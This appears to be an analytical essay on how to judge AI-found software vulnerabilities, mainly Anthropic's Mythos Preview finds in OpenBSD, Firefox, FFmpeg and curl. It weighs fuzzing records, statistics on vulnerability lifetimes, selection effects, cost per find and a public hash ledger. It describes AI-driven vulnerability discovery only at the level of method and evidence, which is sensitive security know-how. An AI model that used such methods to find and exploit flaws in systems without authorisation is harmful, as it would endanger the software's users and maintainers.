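A successor study, *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026), analysed 61,444 bugs and 999,248 builds from 559 projects, after excluding all projects with fewer than ten bugs. The researchers thought continuous fuzzing was unlikely to find almost nothing over a long period, and that a faulty set-up or a harness that tested too little was the more likely cause. They did not test this assumption, and the rule also removed projects that had joined recently. If they are right, someone needs to check a project's harnesses before citing its clean fuzzing record as evidence that the code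 is safe.

Conventional fuzzing was still finding vulnerabilities in FFmpeg eight months before Anthropic announced its find there. In August 2025, an FFmpeg developer counted 57 open issues in OSS-Fuzz, including 17 security vulnerabilities (Michael, 2025, *fuzzer and security issues*). The rate of new issues seemed to be rising.

### How much the fuzzing record adds to an AI find

A particular bug's value as evidence depends on how close fuzzers came to triggering it. The phrase "survived years of fuzzing" can cover three situations, which the table separates.

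| Where the bug was | Example | What the records look like | What the fuzzing record adds to a later AI find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that no fuzzer was built for | DjVuLibre | The code is missing from the coverage report | Nothing |
| Code in the fuzzing build that no input reached | Much of GStreamer | The report lists the line with no executions | Usually very little |
| Code that inputs reached without the triggering state | FFmpeg's H.264 decoder | The report lists the line with many executions | Good evidence that the model found something this kind of fuzzing tends to miss |

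When an AI finds a bug in code that no fuzzer was built for, the discovery deserves the same credit as one in software that nobody has ever fuzzed. Years of fuzzing elsewhere in the program are irrelevant, though the model may still have reasoned well, or someone may have chosen a good place to look.

Fuzzing inputs can fail to reach code for different reasons. If nobody wrote a harness that calls a function, a bug's survival there shows only that testers neglected the function. If a working harness led to the function but strict checks rejected almost every input, a model that constructs an input that passes those checks has done something the fuzzer could not. Görz and colleagues found a few projects where coverage dropped because developers had made checks stricter.

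A bug's survival under fuzzing is better evidence that it is hard to find if the fuzzers ran the faulty code many times without producing the state that triggers it. Even then, the bug may be easier to find by reading the code.

Someone who finds a bug can often show whether the project's own fuzzing harness can reach it by running the triggering file through that harness. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* records such a run, in FFmpeg's harness for the Dirac video format, for a flaw that Claude discovered. If the file triggers the flaw there, the harness can reach the bug and the fuzzers had not produced the right input. The test does not show how long fuzzers had been running that code, so the finder also needs the coverage history, which in curl's case would show the lost year.

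Some of the best-known finds have no fuzzing history to check. Carlini and colleagues' account of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw describes the code and its age but does not mention any fuzzing. Without such a record, the flaw's age is evidence only about how well people had reviewed the code.

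## How old are vulnerabilities when people find them?

A vulnerability's lifetime is the time from the change that introduces it to its discovery or repair. If people usually found vulnerabilities within months, a 27-year-old one would need a special explanation. Several studies have measured lifetimes in large open-source projects, including some in which AI models later made their best-known discoveries. Most of these studies predate the models, so they show how long vulnerabilities lasted when people looked for them with fuzzers and by reading code.

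### Measured lifetimes

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and dated each one by reading old versions of the source code. They found that 87 of them (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the May 1998 release where the study begins. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported. The true median is probably higher, because the count starts at the 1998 release even for older code and leaves out vulnerabilities still undiscovered when the study ended.

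Dating vulnerabilities by hand is slow, so Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues automated it for 5,914 CVE entries from 11 projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). Their program finds when somebody last changed each line that a fix removed, or the lines around those it added. It then averages the dates, giving more weight to commits that account for more of the lines. The researchers checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced. Its estimates were on average 117 days too long, but the errors had a standard deviation of 932 days, so the method is useful for the average of many vulnerabilities but unreliable for a single one.

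The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and the median was just under three years. Projects differed widely:

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the code behind Google's Chrome browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump (a network traffic analyser) | 8.7 | 8.9 |

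A more recent measurement of Linux bugs gives much shorter lifetimes. Developers who fix a Linux bug often add a tag naming the commit that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 of these tagged fixes and found a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. Only 4.2% of the bugs had lasted more than ten years. Qu was also presenting her own bug-detection tool.

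The two Linux figures seem to differ mainly because they count different things. Qu included bugs of every kind, and only 158 of her records carry a CVE number, while Alexopoulos and colleagues used only CVE entries. Users soon notice a bug that crashes their machines, but a vulnerability may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it. The CVE figure of 4.7 years is the better baseline for judging an AI's security finds.

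Neither study can measure the full age of Linux bugs that predate April 2005, when the kernel's git history starts. The longest lifetime in Qu's data, 20.7 years, is the time from then until she collected the data in January 2026, so that bug may be older. Alexopoulos and colleagues dropped from their hand-traced sample any Linux vulnerability that led back to the first git commit, because its real age was unknown. Flaws of 20 years or more therefore look rarer in these datasets than they are. The Linux NFS flaw that Carlini found with Claude Code dates from 2003, so neither study could have recorded its full age.

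Software is also getting older. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the mean lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. In the four projects where they also examined code age, lifetimes followed the average age of the code. Some record ages were impossible before because the code wasn't old enough. For example, FFmpeg's H.264 decoder was 12 years old in 2015, so nobody could have found a 16-year-old vulnerability in it then.

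### The hazard rate

A discovery curve plots the total number of vulnerabilities found in a body of code against time. It usually flattens, which can happen because fewer vulnerabilities remain or because each remaining one has become less likely to be found. The hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody finds a vulnerability that is still undiscovered, so it measures only the second effect.

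Suppose that programmers introduce 1,000 vulnerabilities in one year and no more afterwards. The table follows them under three invented hazard rates.

| Chance per year of finding each surviving vulnerability | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 25 years | Found between years 20 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 20% for all of them | 107 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Falling overall: 36% for half of them, 4% for the other half | 338 | 221 | 180 | 41 |
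| Rising: 4% for 20 years, then 50% | 665 | 442 | 14 | 428 |

If the discovery rate is constant, the 12 vulnerabilities that last 20 years do so by chance, and their age is not evidence that they are harder to find than the other 988. If programmers also add new vulnerabilities at a steady pace, most of those present at any moment are young.

In the second row, each vulnerability has a fixed chance of being found, but people find the easy half first. The discovery rate for the whole group therefore drops from 20% in the first year to about 4%. Almost everything left after 20 years belongs to the hard half, and the stock of undiscovered vulnerabilities keeps getting older. Anthropic's argument depends on something like this being true. Even then, "hard" may only mean that people seldom look at that code.

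In the last row, a better search method arrives or many more people start searching, and they find hundreds of old vulnerabilities within a few years, although none was harder to find than the rest. The ages of these vulnerabilities reflect how long they existed before the search improved. A single 20-year-old vulnerability could turn up in any row, so finding one doesn't show which row describes real software. The number of old vulnerabilities found in a short period is more informative.

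Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the vulnerability lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, a range that covers 98% of the data. A constant hazard rate produces this kind of curve. The share of vulnerabilities that last more than t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean lifetime. With a mean of 4.1 years, a vulnerability would have about a 22% chance of being discovered each year, and about 2% of vulnerabilities would last more than 16 years.

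The same formula gives estimates for individual projects. With FFmpeg's mean of 3.0 years, about one vulnerability in 200 would reach 16 years. With PHP's mean of 7.9 years, about one in 16 would reach 22 years. If the PHP flaws are 22 years old, they are less unusual for PHP than the younger FFmpeg flaw is for FFmpeg. These figures are rough. The real data contain fewer lifetimes above 16 years than the curve predicts, partly because much of the code is not old enough.

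The shape of the curve and the similar lifetimes of different types of vulnerability led Alexopoulos and colleagues to conclude that their results fit a picture in which all vulnerabilities in a project are equal and people find them in random order. If that picture is right, a bug that survives for decades does so by luck. But their data contain only vulnerabilities that somebody found, so the study is good evidence about those and weak evidence about the rest. Even if half of all vulnerabilities were so obscure that nobody ever found them, the lifetimes of the other half could still follow a perfect exponential curve.

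Ozment and Schechter's study suits this question better because it followed one fixed set of code. Reports of vulnerabilities from the 1998 release fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. If each remaining vulnerability had a constant chance of about 18% a year of being found, reports would drop by the same amount because fewer vulnerabilities would be left to find, so the hazard rate need not have fallen. At that constant rate, there would also be about a 40% chance that at least one vulnerability of that generation was still there in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its OpenBSD find. Even under this assumption, which is the least favourable to old survivors, finding one flaw from 1998 would not be very surprising.

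The detailed pattern of dates suggests that the discovery rate fell over time. Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD reports. Of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried, only a logarithmic one, in which discoveries decline more slowly, was acceptable. It estimated that 67.6% of the 1998 vulnerabilities had been found by late 2005.

Researchers had disagreed about whether the rate of discovery falls over time. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software over long periods. Ozment and Schechter objected that his database did not reliably record when each vulnerability was introduced. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both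 had become less vulnerable. The evidence leans towards some depletion of vulnerabilities in these two projects, but it is not enough to estimate how much harder a 27-year-old bug should be to find than a five-year-old one.

### Old bugs that people found

People were finding very old vulnerabilities well before language models could help. In the Alexopoulos study, the median vulnerability in Tcpdump was nearly nine years old. Four of the five longest-lived cases in the hand-traced sample were in Linux. All four were memory errors with CVE numbers from 2019, and each had lasted about 5,000 days, or more than 13 years.

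Researchers found two of those four in the code that handles USB devices, using syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating-system kernels. Fuzzing had already found a batch of vulnerabilities in the same code in 2017. It found another batch in 2019, and a different fuzzer that imitates USB devices later found still more. Alexopoulos and colleagues take this as a warning that calling code "already fuzzed" may mislead, even for a small part of a large system. The old USB flaws turned up when somebody improved the method or resumed the work.

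Qu describes a Linux bug that lasted 19 years. In August 2006, a developer fixing one fault in the kernel's network filter introduced another, which could stop the system from cleaning up after itself. Another developer fixed it in August 2025. Running one of the kernel's own tests repeatedly for about 20 minutes would expose the bug, but apparently nobody had done so. It lasted so long more because of a gap in routine testing than because the code was subtle.

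Some famous vulnerabilities were also old when people found them. Shellshock, a flaw in the command shell Bash that became public in 2014, is usually dated to 1989, which makes it almost as old as the OpenBSD flaw. The security company Qualys published Baron Samedit in 2021 and PwnKit in 2022. Both are flaws in standard Linux administration tools, and their ages are usually given as about 10 and 12 years.

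Each of these bugs also went unfound for decades before someone discovered it, so the OpenBSD flaw's age does not show that nobody could have found it, though these cases do not prove that a person would have found that flaw.

### Age and scrutiny

Hours of security review are a better guide than age to how hard a bug is to find, but almost nobody records them. Suppose one program is 30 years old and gets one hour of review a year, while another is five years old and gets 1,000 hours a year. A bug present from the start has survived 30 hours of review in the older program and 5,000 in the younger one.

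Ozment and Schechter saw it as a basic limit of their study that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. A decline in reports may therefore mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more people find more flaws, or because more flaws need more people to fix them, but either way the count depends on labour as well as on the code.

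In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) proposed judging software by how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and the complexity of the flaws they found. He was writing about whole products, but the same questions work for a single old bug.

The flaws found in EPICS are the oldest in the public record, at up to 31.5 years, and its code has probably had the least scrutiny. Few people outside laboratories have had a reason to search it for vulnerabilities, and it is much less known than OpenBSD as a worthwhile target. Cipher reportedly found the flaws in less than four hours. That speed could reflect a very capable system or code that nobody had searched. The flaws' ages don't help us decide which, because we should expect even an easy bug to survive 31.5 years if hardly anyone looked for it.

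OpenBSD has a much better record of scrutiny, but the extensive security audit that helped make its reputation almost certainly came too early to cover the flaw that Mythos Preview found. Anthropic dates that flaw to a feature added in 1998. OpenBSD's developers carried out the audit before version 2.2. New versions appear about every six months and version 2.3 came out in May 1998, so the audit must have ended around late 1997.

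Better evidence comes from 1998 to 2005, when people reported ten vulnerabilities in one of the directories that hold OpenBSD's kernel networking code. Seven of them dated from the 1998 release or earlier. Somebody was clearly examining the networking code and finding old flaws in it, while the flaw that Mythos Preview later found went unreported. This makes its survival more impressive than that of the EPICS flaws, although it does not prove that any skilled reviewer studied the faulty lines.

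PHP offers the most direct evidence of scrutiny, because the auditors who examined it in 2024 came across the bug itself.

Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search old code very differently from even older code, though they did not measure this. If they are right, age is a fair proxy for how much scrutiny code has received within a single project. But they also write that security researchers traditionally concentrate on newer and less-tested code. If that habit is strong, the oldest parts of a program may have received most of their review long ago, with the tools of the time.

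### The discovery rate in Firefox

Firefox allows a stronger comparison, because Mozilla has published how many security bugs it fixed before and after it began using AI. The comparison covers the same software and organisation, and it does not depend on one remarkable bug. Firefox has also been closely scrutinised, as Mozilla has fuzzed it for years and pays outside researchers for bug reports.

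According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs, more than in all of 2025, when the monthly number was generally between 20 and 30. The number had already risen from 25 in January to 61 in February and 76 in March, according to the figures from Mozilla's chart given in Willison's (2026) commentary of the same title.

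Mozilla credits 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview, all of them in Firefox 150. It divides the other internal finds into three roughly equal groups, which gives this breakdown:

| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's AI system with other models | about 37 |
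| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The widely quoted figure of 271 is 64% of the total, but it excludes the bugs Mythos Preview found that Mozilla fixed in other releases. Including those, the model's share is about 73%.

In April, outside reports alone exceeded Mozilla's usual monthly total for 2025, and bugs found through fuzzing and other internal methods roughly matched it. Mythos Preview was not responsible for either increase. Outside researchers may have been using other AI models, and Mozilla's staff may have been clearing bugs faster than usual. Whatever the reason, part of April's rise came from greater effort overall, so the 2025 average is not a precise estimate of what April's total would have been without Mythos Preview.

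Mozilla attributes the change to better models and better techniques for using them. Its first experiments, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false positives to be practical. In early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla more than a dozen confirmed bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that its engineers fixed them in time for Firefox 148. Mozilla then built its own scaffold, similar to Anthropic's, on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The team first ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 and found dozens more bugs, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

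This order of events helps separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Mozilla already had a working scaffold when it switched to Mythos Preview, and the monthly total then rose from 76 to 423. Of the bugs fixed in April, the system found about eight times as many with Mythos Preview as with all other models combined. That is good evidence that the newer model was better at this work, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Mozilla has not published how many runs or how much computing each model used, and a new model that gets most of the runs will also get most of the finds. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which is a lot of labour to put into security fixes. The chart also counts bugs when Mozilla ships the fix, so April may include several weeks of finds.

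A rising hazard rate would also produce a burst like April's. Firefox had accumulated undiscovered bugs for more than 20 years, and a new method can find many of them at once. The monthly rate at that moment depends on the size of the backlog as well as the strength of the method. Alexopoulos and colleagues had similarly expected fuzzing to cause a surge of very old finds in Linux, followed by a fall in lifetimes. They saw neither, possibly because most bugs found by kernel fuzzing never receive a CVE number.

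If the April bugs came from an old backlog, many of them should be old. Mozilla has released details of only a dozen, which it calls a somewhat arbitrary selection, and gives ages for two. A flaw in the handling of a form element was 15 years old, and one in a system for transforming documents was 20. Two ages are not enough to describe 271 bugs, and a batch that large would probably include some very old ones whoever found it. The dates of all 271 would allow a direct comparison with the Firefox vulnerabilities that people found before 2022, which had a median age of three years. That comparison would show whether the model is finding much older bugs that earlier methods repeatedly missed, or finding bugs of the usual kinds and ages much faster.

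Later figures are harder to compare. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla still uses advanced language models to find bugs and that many recent releases have contained more security fixes. But Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, and Mozilla changed how it counts bugs. It used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a few shared CVE numbers, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 appeared as three entries. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so the number of CVE entries would jump in 2026 even if the number of bugs had stayed the same.

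Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159, released in late October, had 167 security patches. If each patch fixes one bug, that is about half the number of internally found bugs in Firefox 150, but still several times the number for a typical month in 2025. Some of these bugs may be in code written since April, so the figure cannot show how much of the old backlog remains.

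## How were the published bugs selected?

Mozilla chose which dozen Firefox bugs to describe in detail. Most long-dormant bugs become famous in a similar way, after someone searches a lot of code and then someone picks a few results to show. This can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see were not drawn at random. Anthropic has published enough about its own search for readers to trace each choice that led to a bug being showcased.

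### From the target to the headline

People choose the target, and Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because their team had long experience with them. Choosing a target before the search does not by itself make the model look more skilled than it is. The published bugs would overstate its skill if Anthropic had searched many programs and described only those where it found something striking. The launch post does not list the programs searched, so readers cannot tell from it whether this happened.

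Before a search, Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the Internet or handles logins may get a 5. The runs start with the highest-rated files and work down. Afterwards, the copy of Claude that screens the reports also removes valid but minor problems that would affect almost nobody. Both steps are part of the skill under test, since a human expert also has to decide where to look and what to ignore.

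The later selection steps depend on the results. Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to professional reviewers first, then to the maintainers, and normally keeps the details secret until there is a fix. At the launch on 7 April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic could say little about the rest without helping attackers.

Waiting for a patch before naming a bug favours projects that respond quickly. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the public record of the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic reported it on 19 March. The maintainers replied the same day and released a patch on 25 March, less than two weeks before the launch. Anthropic could not have named an equally old bug at launch if the software's maintainer were a volunteer with no time to fix it. Projects with fast security teams are probably also among the most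 carefully audited, so the published bugs may come from better-tested software than the typical find does.

Carlini and colleagues call the published bugs a lower bound on what will emerge. That is fair as a claim about the number of bugs, and some of the unpublished ones may be more impressive. But Anthropic called the OpenBSD flaw the most critical bug its OpenBSD search found, so a reader who treats it as typical will overrate the other finds.

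Outsiders could check very little at first. In April, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly named Project Glasswing (Garrity, 2026, *Tracking CVEs Attributed to Anthropic Researchers and Project Glasswing*).

Far more had become public by 2 November, when Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals for all its Claude models:

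| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Most candidates dropped out of the table because nobody had yet had time to examine them. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. The outside firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% therefore does not necessarily apply to the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed, especially as Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' check.

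Counts of reported findings can be too high. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number fell between October and November because the company discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings.

### What a find costs

Anthropic's thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20 each on average. Depending on what one counts, the search gives very different prices for a find:

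| What the price includes | Cost per find |
|---|---|
| Only the run that found the 27-year-old flaw | Under $50 |
| All runs, shared among 40 findings | Under $500 |
| All runs, charged to the 27-year-old flaw | Under $20,000 |

The figure of 40 is an assumption, because Carlini and colleagues write only that the search produced "several dozen" other findings. They published less about the FFmpeg search, which took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

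The $50 price excludes failed runs, which anyone repeating the search would also have to pay for. If a run costs c dollars on average and finds the flaw with probability q, finding it takes 1/q runs on average, for an expected cost of c/q. If c is $20 and q is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $20,000.

A single success is also a poor basis for estimating q. If one run in 1,000 found the flaw, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At $20 a run, the expected cost of another success would then be between $3,600 and about $800,000. This calculation assumes that the runs repeated one experiment, but Anthropic directed them at different files. Someone who already knew the right file could expect to pay much less.

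These prices exclude the wages of the people who built the scaffold and checked the reports, and the cost of searches in other programs that found nothing worth announcing. Counting the failures raises the price of the find to $20,000, which is 400 times the lowest figure but still cheap, since it would pay a professional auditor for only a few weeks.

### How old should the oldest find be?

At the launch, Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of the bugs Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest so far was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. They also reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The 27-year figure is therefore the highest age in a very large collection, and the highest age tends to rise as a collection grows.

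If vulnerability lifetimes follow an exponential curve with a mean of 4 years, close to the 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, then e^(−20/4), or about 0.7%, last more than 20 years. It would be surprising if a single find were that old, but among 1,000 finds we should expect about seven, and the chance of seeing none is only about 0.1%.

The expected age of the oldest find follows from the constant hazard rate behind an exponential curve. Under a constant rate, a vulnerability that has already lasted ten years has the same expected time left as a new one. Imagine 1,000 vulnerabilities that all begin on the same day. While all 1,000 are undiscovered, the average wait for the first discovery is 4/1,000 of a year. The next wait averages 4/999 of a year, and so on until only one vulnerability is left, which lasts another 4 years on average. Adding up the waits gives

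4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000).

The sum in brackets is the 1,000th harmonic number, about 7.49, so the oldest of 1,000 finds should be about 30 years old. Other means and other numbers of finds give these expected ages, in years:

| Number of finds | Mean of 3.0 years (FFmpeg) | Mean of 4 years | Mean of 4.7 years (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 24.4 |
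| 1,000 | 22.5 | 29.9 | 35.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 46.0 |

If bugs have a mean age of 4 years, finding ten times as many raises the expected age of the oldest by about nine years. A company can therefore announce older bugs than its rivals because it has found more, even if its tool is no better at finding old ones.

The calculation assumes that the ages are independent, that all vulnerabilities have the same constant hazard rate, and that the AI finds old and new ones equally easily. An AI search finds its bugs within weeks, while the lifetime studies cover discoveries over many years. This makes no difference if programmers add vulnerabilities at a steady pace, because the ages of those undiscovered at any moment then follow the same exponential curve. If some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, very old finds are more likely than the calculation suggests, because the hard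 ones accumulate. The ages are probably not independent, since one careless change can introduce several vulnerabilities at once. This would lower the expected record age, because 1,000 finds may be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The age of the software also limits the result. If every program searched were exactly 25 years old, no bug found could be older than that, and cutting the curve off at 25 years would lower the expected record from 30 years to about 23.5. Many of the higher ages in the table are impossible for most software.

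For 3,000 finds and a mean of 4.1 years, the formula gives an expected age of 35 years for the oldest bug, which is older than nearly all software still in use. A 27-year-old bug is therefore no older than we should expect from a search on Anthropic's scale with no special talent for finding old bugs. Finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities is impressive, but the age of the oldest adds very little evidence of skill. It would be better evidence if far more than 0.7% of the finds had lasted over 20 years, though only after allowing for which projects they came from.

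Journalists and vendors pick the oldest bug from small collections too. In June 2026, a new version of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, none rated above medium severity. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) took its headline from the oldest, which dated from March 2001. AISLE (2026), which sells an AI security system and had found six of the 18, also used the title of its announcement to call this flaw the oldest issue ever reported in curl.

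A 25-year-old flaw looks remarkable if the mean is 4 years, because the oldest of 18 finds should then be only about 14 years old, but vulnerabilities in curl last much longer. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, writes in *Daniel's week June 26, 2026* (Stenberg 2026) that each of curl's 20 longest-lived vulnerabilities was more than 20 years old when somebody found it. The project had published about 206 CVE entries by then, and a mean of 4 years would predict one or two that old.

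An exponential curve must have a mean of about 8.6 years to produce 20 of them. With that mean, the oldest of 18 finds should be about 30 years old, which is roughly the age of curl. Given the project's history, a 25-year-old flaw is not unusual.

### One scan of curl

The best-known scan that found very little was of curl, a month before that release. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project offered him access to Mythos Preview. Weeks passed without the access arriving, so he accepted when someone who already had it offered to scan curl for him.

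He received the report on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one of the five and rated it low in severity. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The team considered the remaining one an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, almost all of them accurately. It reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

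Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had, but added that curl was only one project and the model might do much better elsewhere. He considers AI tools in general far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

Defenders of the model reply that curl was an unusually hard target. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already scanned it. Those scans led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more CVE entries. Stenberg himself notes that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Because curl mainly transfers data, it also has a smaller attack surface (the parts of a program an attacker can reach) than a browser or operating system.

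This reply explains only part of the result, because curl still contained many vulnerabilities. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late May the team had confirmed twelve for the next release, already a project record, and the final number was 18. The flaw from 2001 was certainly in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned, and most of the others probably were too. The model missed those that were there, either because it could not recognise them or because the scan was not thorough enough.

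Nobody has published how extensive the model's search was, and Stenberg did not ask how much computing it took. The report's note on method describes a person directing copies of the model that read files in parallel, then checking each suspected flaw against the source code. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw, as in the OpenBSD search, a hundred runs would still miss it about 90% of the time. A single scan of unknown size is therefore weak evidence about the model's limits.

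AISLE argues from the June release that a well-built scaffold can outperform the most powerful models at a fraction of the cost. It counts six CVE entries for its own system and one each for researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But AISLE does not compare how much effort each group made, even though it says Stenberg's post had set off a wave of research on curl. The comparison also leaves out any other software those groups may have been searching.

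The later numbers also depend on how much people searched and reported. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and the next release fixed nine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, then announced that 22 more would be fixed on 14 October, including the project's first of high severity since 2023. In November, Anthropic's own scanning service reported another 45 and rated all but one of them low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg accepts that 41 of these reports identified real problems but calls their severity trivial. Six months earlier, a scan of curl with an Anthropic model had produced a single minor vulnerability.

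The public knows about the first curl scan because Stenberg described it on his widely read blog. Anthropic had little reason to announce a scan that found one minor flaw, and few maintainers have his audience. Firefox became the standard example of the model's success because the model found so many bugs in it. Estimating how the model performs on a typical project would require results from every project scanned, including those where neither Anthropic nor the maintainers saw anything worth reporting.

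### Hashes and the public ledger

Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that readers could not easily check claims about secret bugs, and offered cryptographic hashes as a partial remedy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and the same file always gives the same string. With a good function such as SHA-3, nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from the string or produce two different files with the same string. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret report now and the report itself after the bug is fixed. Anyone can then recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

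The launch post contained 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, for targets including web browsers, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. On 17 July, 101 days after the launch, they had not replaced any of the 15. For a flaw reported on launch day, the deadline was 20 August.

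A matching hash proves that the company had that exact document when the hash became public, so it could not have learned of the bug from somebody else's announcement in June and then claimed to have known about it in April. The hash does not prove that the bug was real, serious or new, or that a model found it. According to a footnote in the launch post, the hashed files "could be empty". Hashes alone do not prevent selective publication, because a company could publish hashes of 1,000 reports, release the best 15 reports and quietly delete the other hashes.

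Anthropic's ledger, launched on 22 May, makes such deletion harder. It lists hashes for findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Under its rules for the ledger, Anthropic never removes a hash and marks abandoned ones as withdrawn or duplicate. The hashed document includes the project, the bug's location and description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Anthropic publishes the document when the period it allows for a fix, called the disclosure window, closes.

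In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) found that in June the ledger listed only 27 fixed findings, with none added in the nearly three weeks since its launch. Ten others were still secret after the 90-day limit in Anthropic's disclosure policy, though the policy allows extensions.

After a large update in late August, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries in the ledger: 202 fixed, 2,096 reported but not marked as fixed, 191 not yet reported, 245 withdrawn and two duplicates. He could tell that the fixed findings came from 113 projects. Anthropic hides a project's name until it opens the finding, so it must have opened those 202, or about 7% of the ledger. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. The dashboard doesn't give the total number opened, but it lists about 100 opened findings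 that have a public advisory.

Garrity questioned whether as many of Anthropic's findings were real as the company claimed, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash, and maintainers can take months to fix a real bug. He also counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This count is more informative, because a hash cannot show whether somebody else already knew about the bug.

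The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. The entry for the FreeBSD flaw has a commitment date of 20 March, but the creation date written in the hashed document is 14 May. A hash depends on every character of a document, so nobody could have computed this one before the text included the May date. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that the commitment date comes from company records and can be earlier than the hash. For a finding that is still secret, the safest date is the day an outsider saved a copy of the ledger with the hash in it.

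The ledger also omits runs that found nothing and projects that Anthropic searched without success, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate or a full cost per find. The hashed documents have no field for the date the bug was introduced, but for opened findings, researchers could work out that date from the project's commit history. They could then compare the ages of a few hundred finds with published bug lifetimes for the same projects, although quickly patched bugs would still be overrepresented.

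## Could the model have learned of the bug from its training data?

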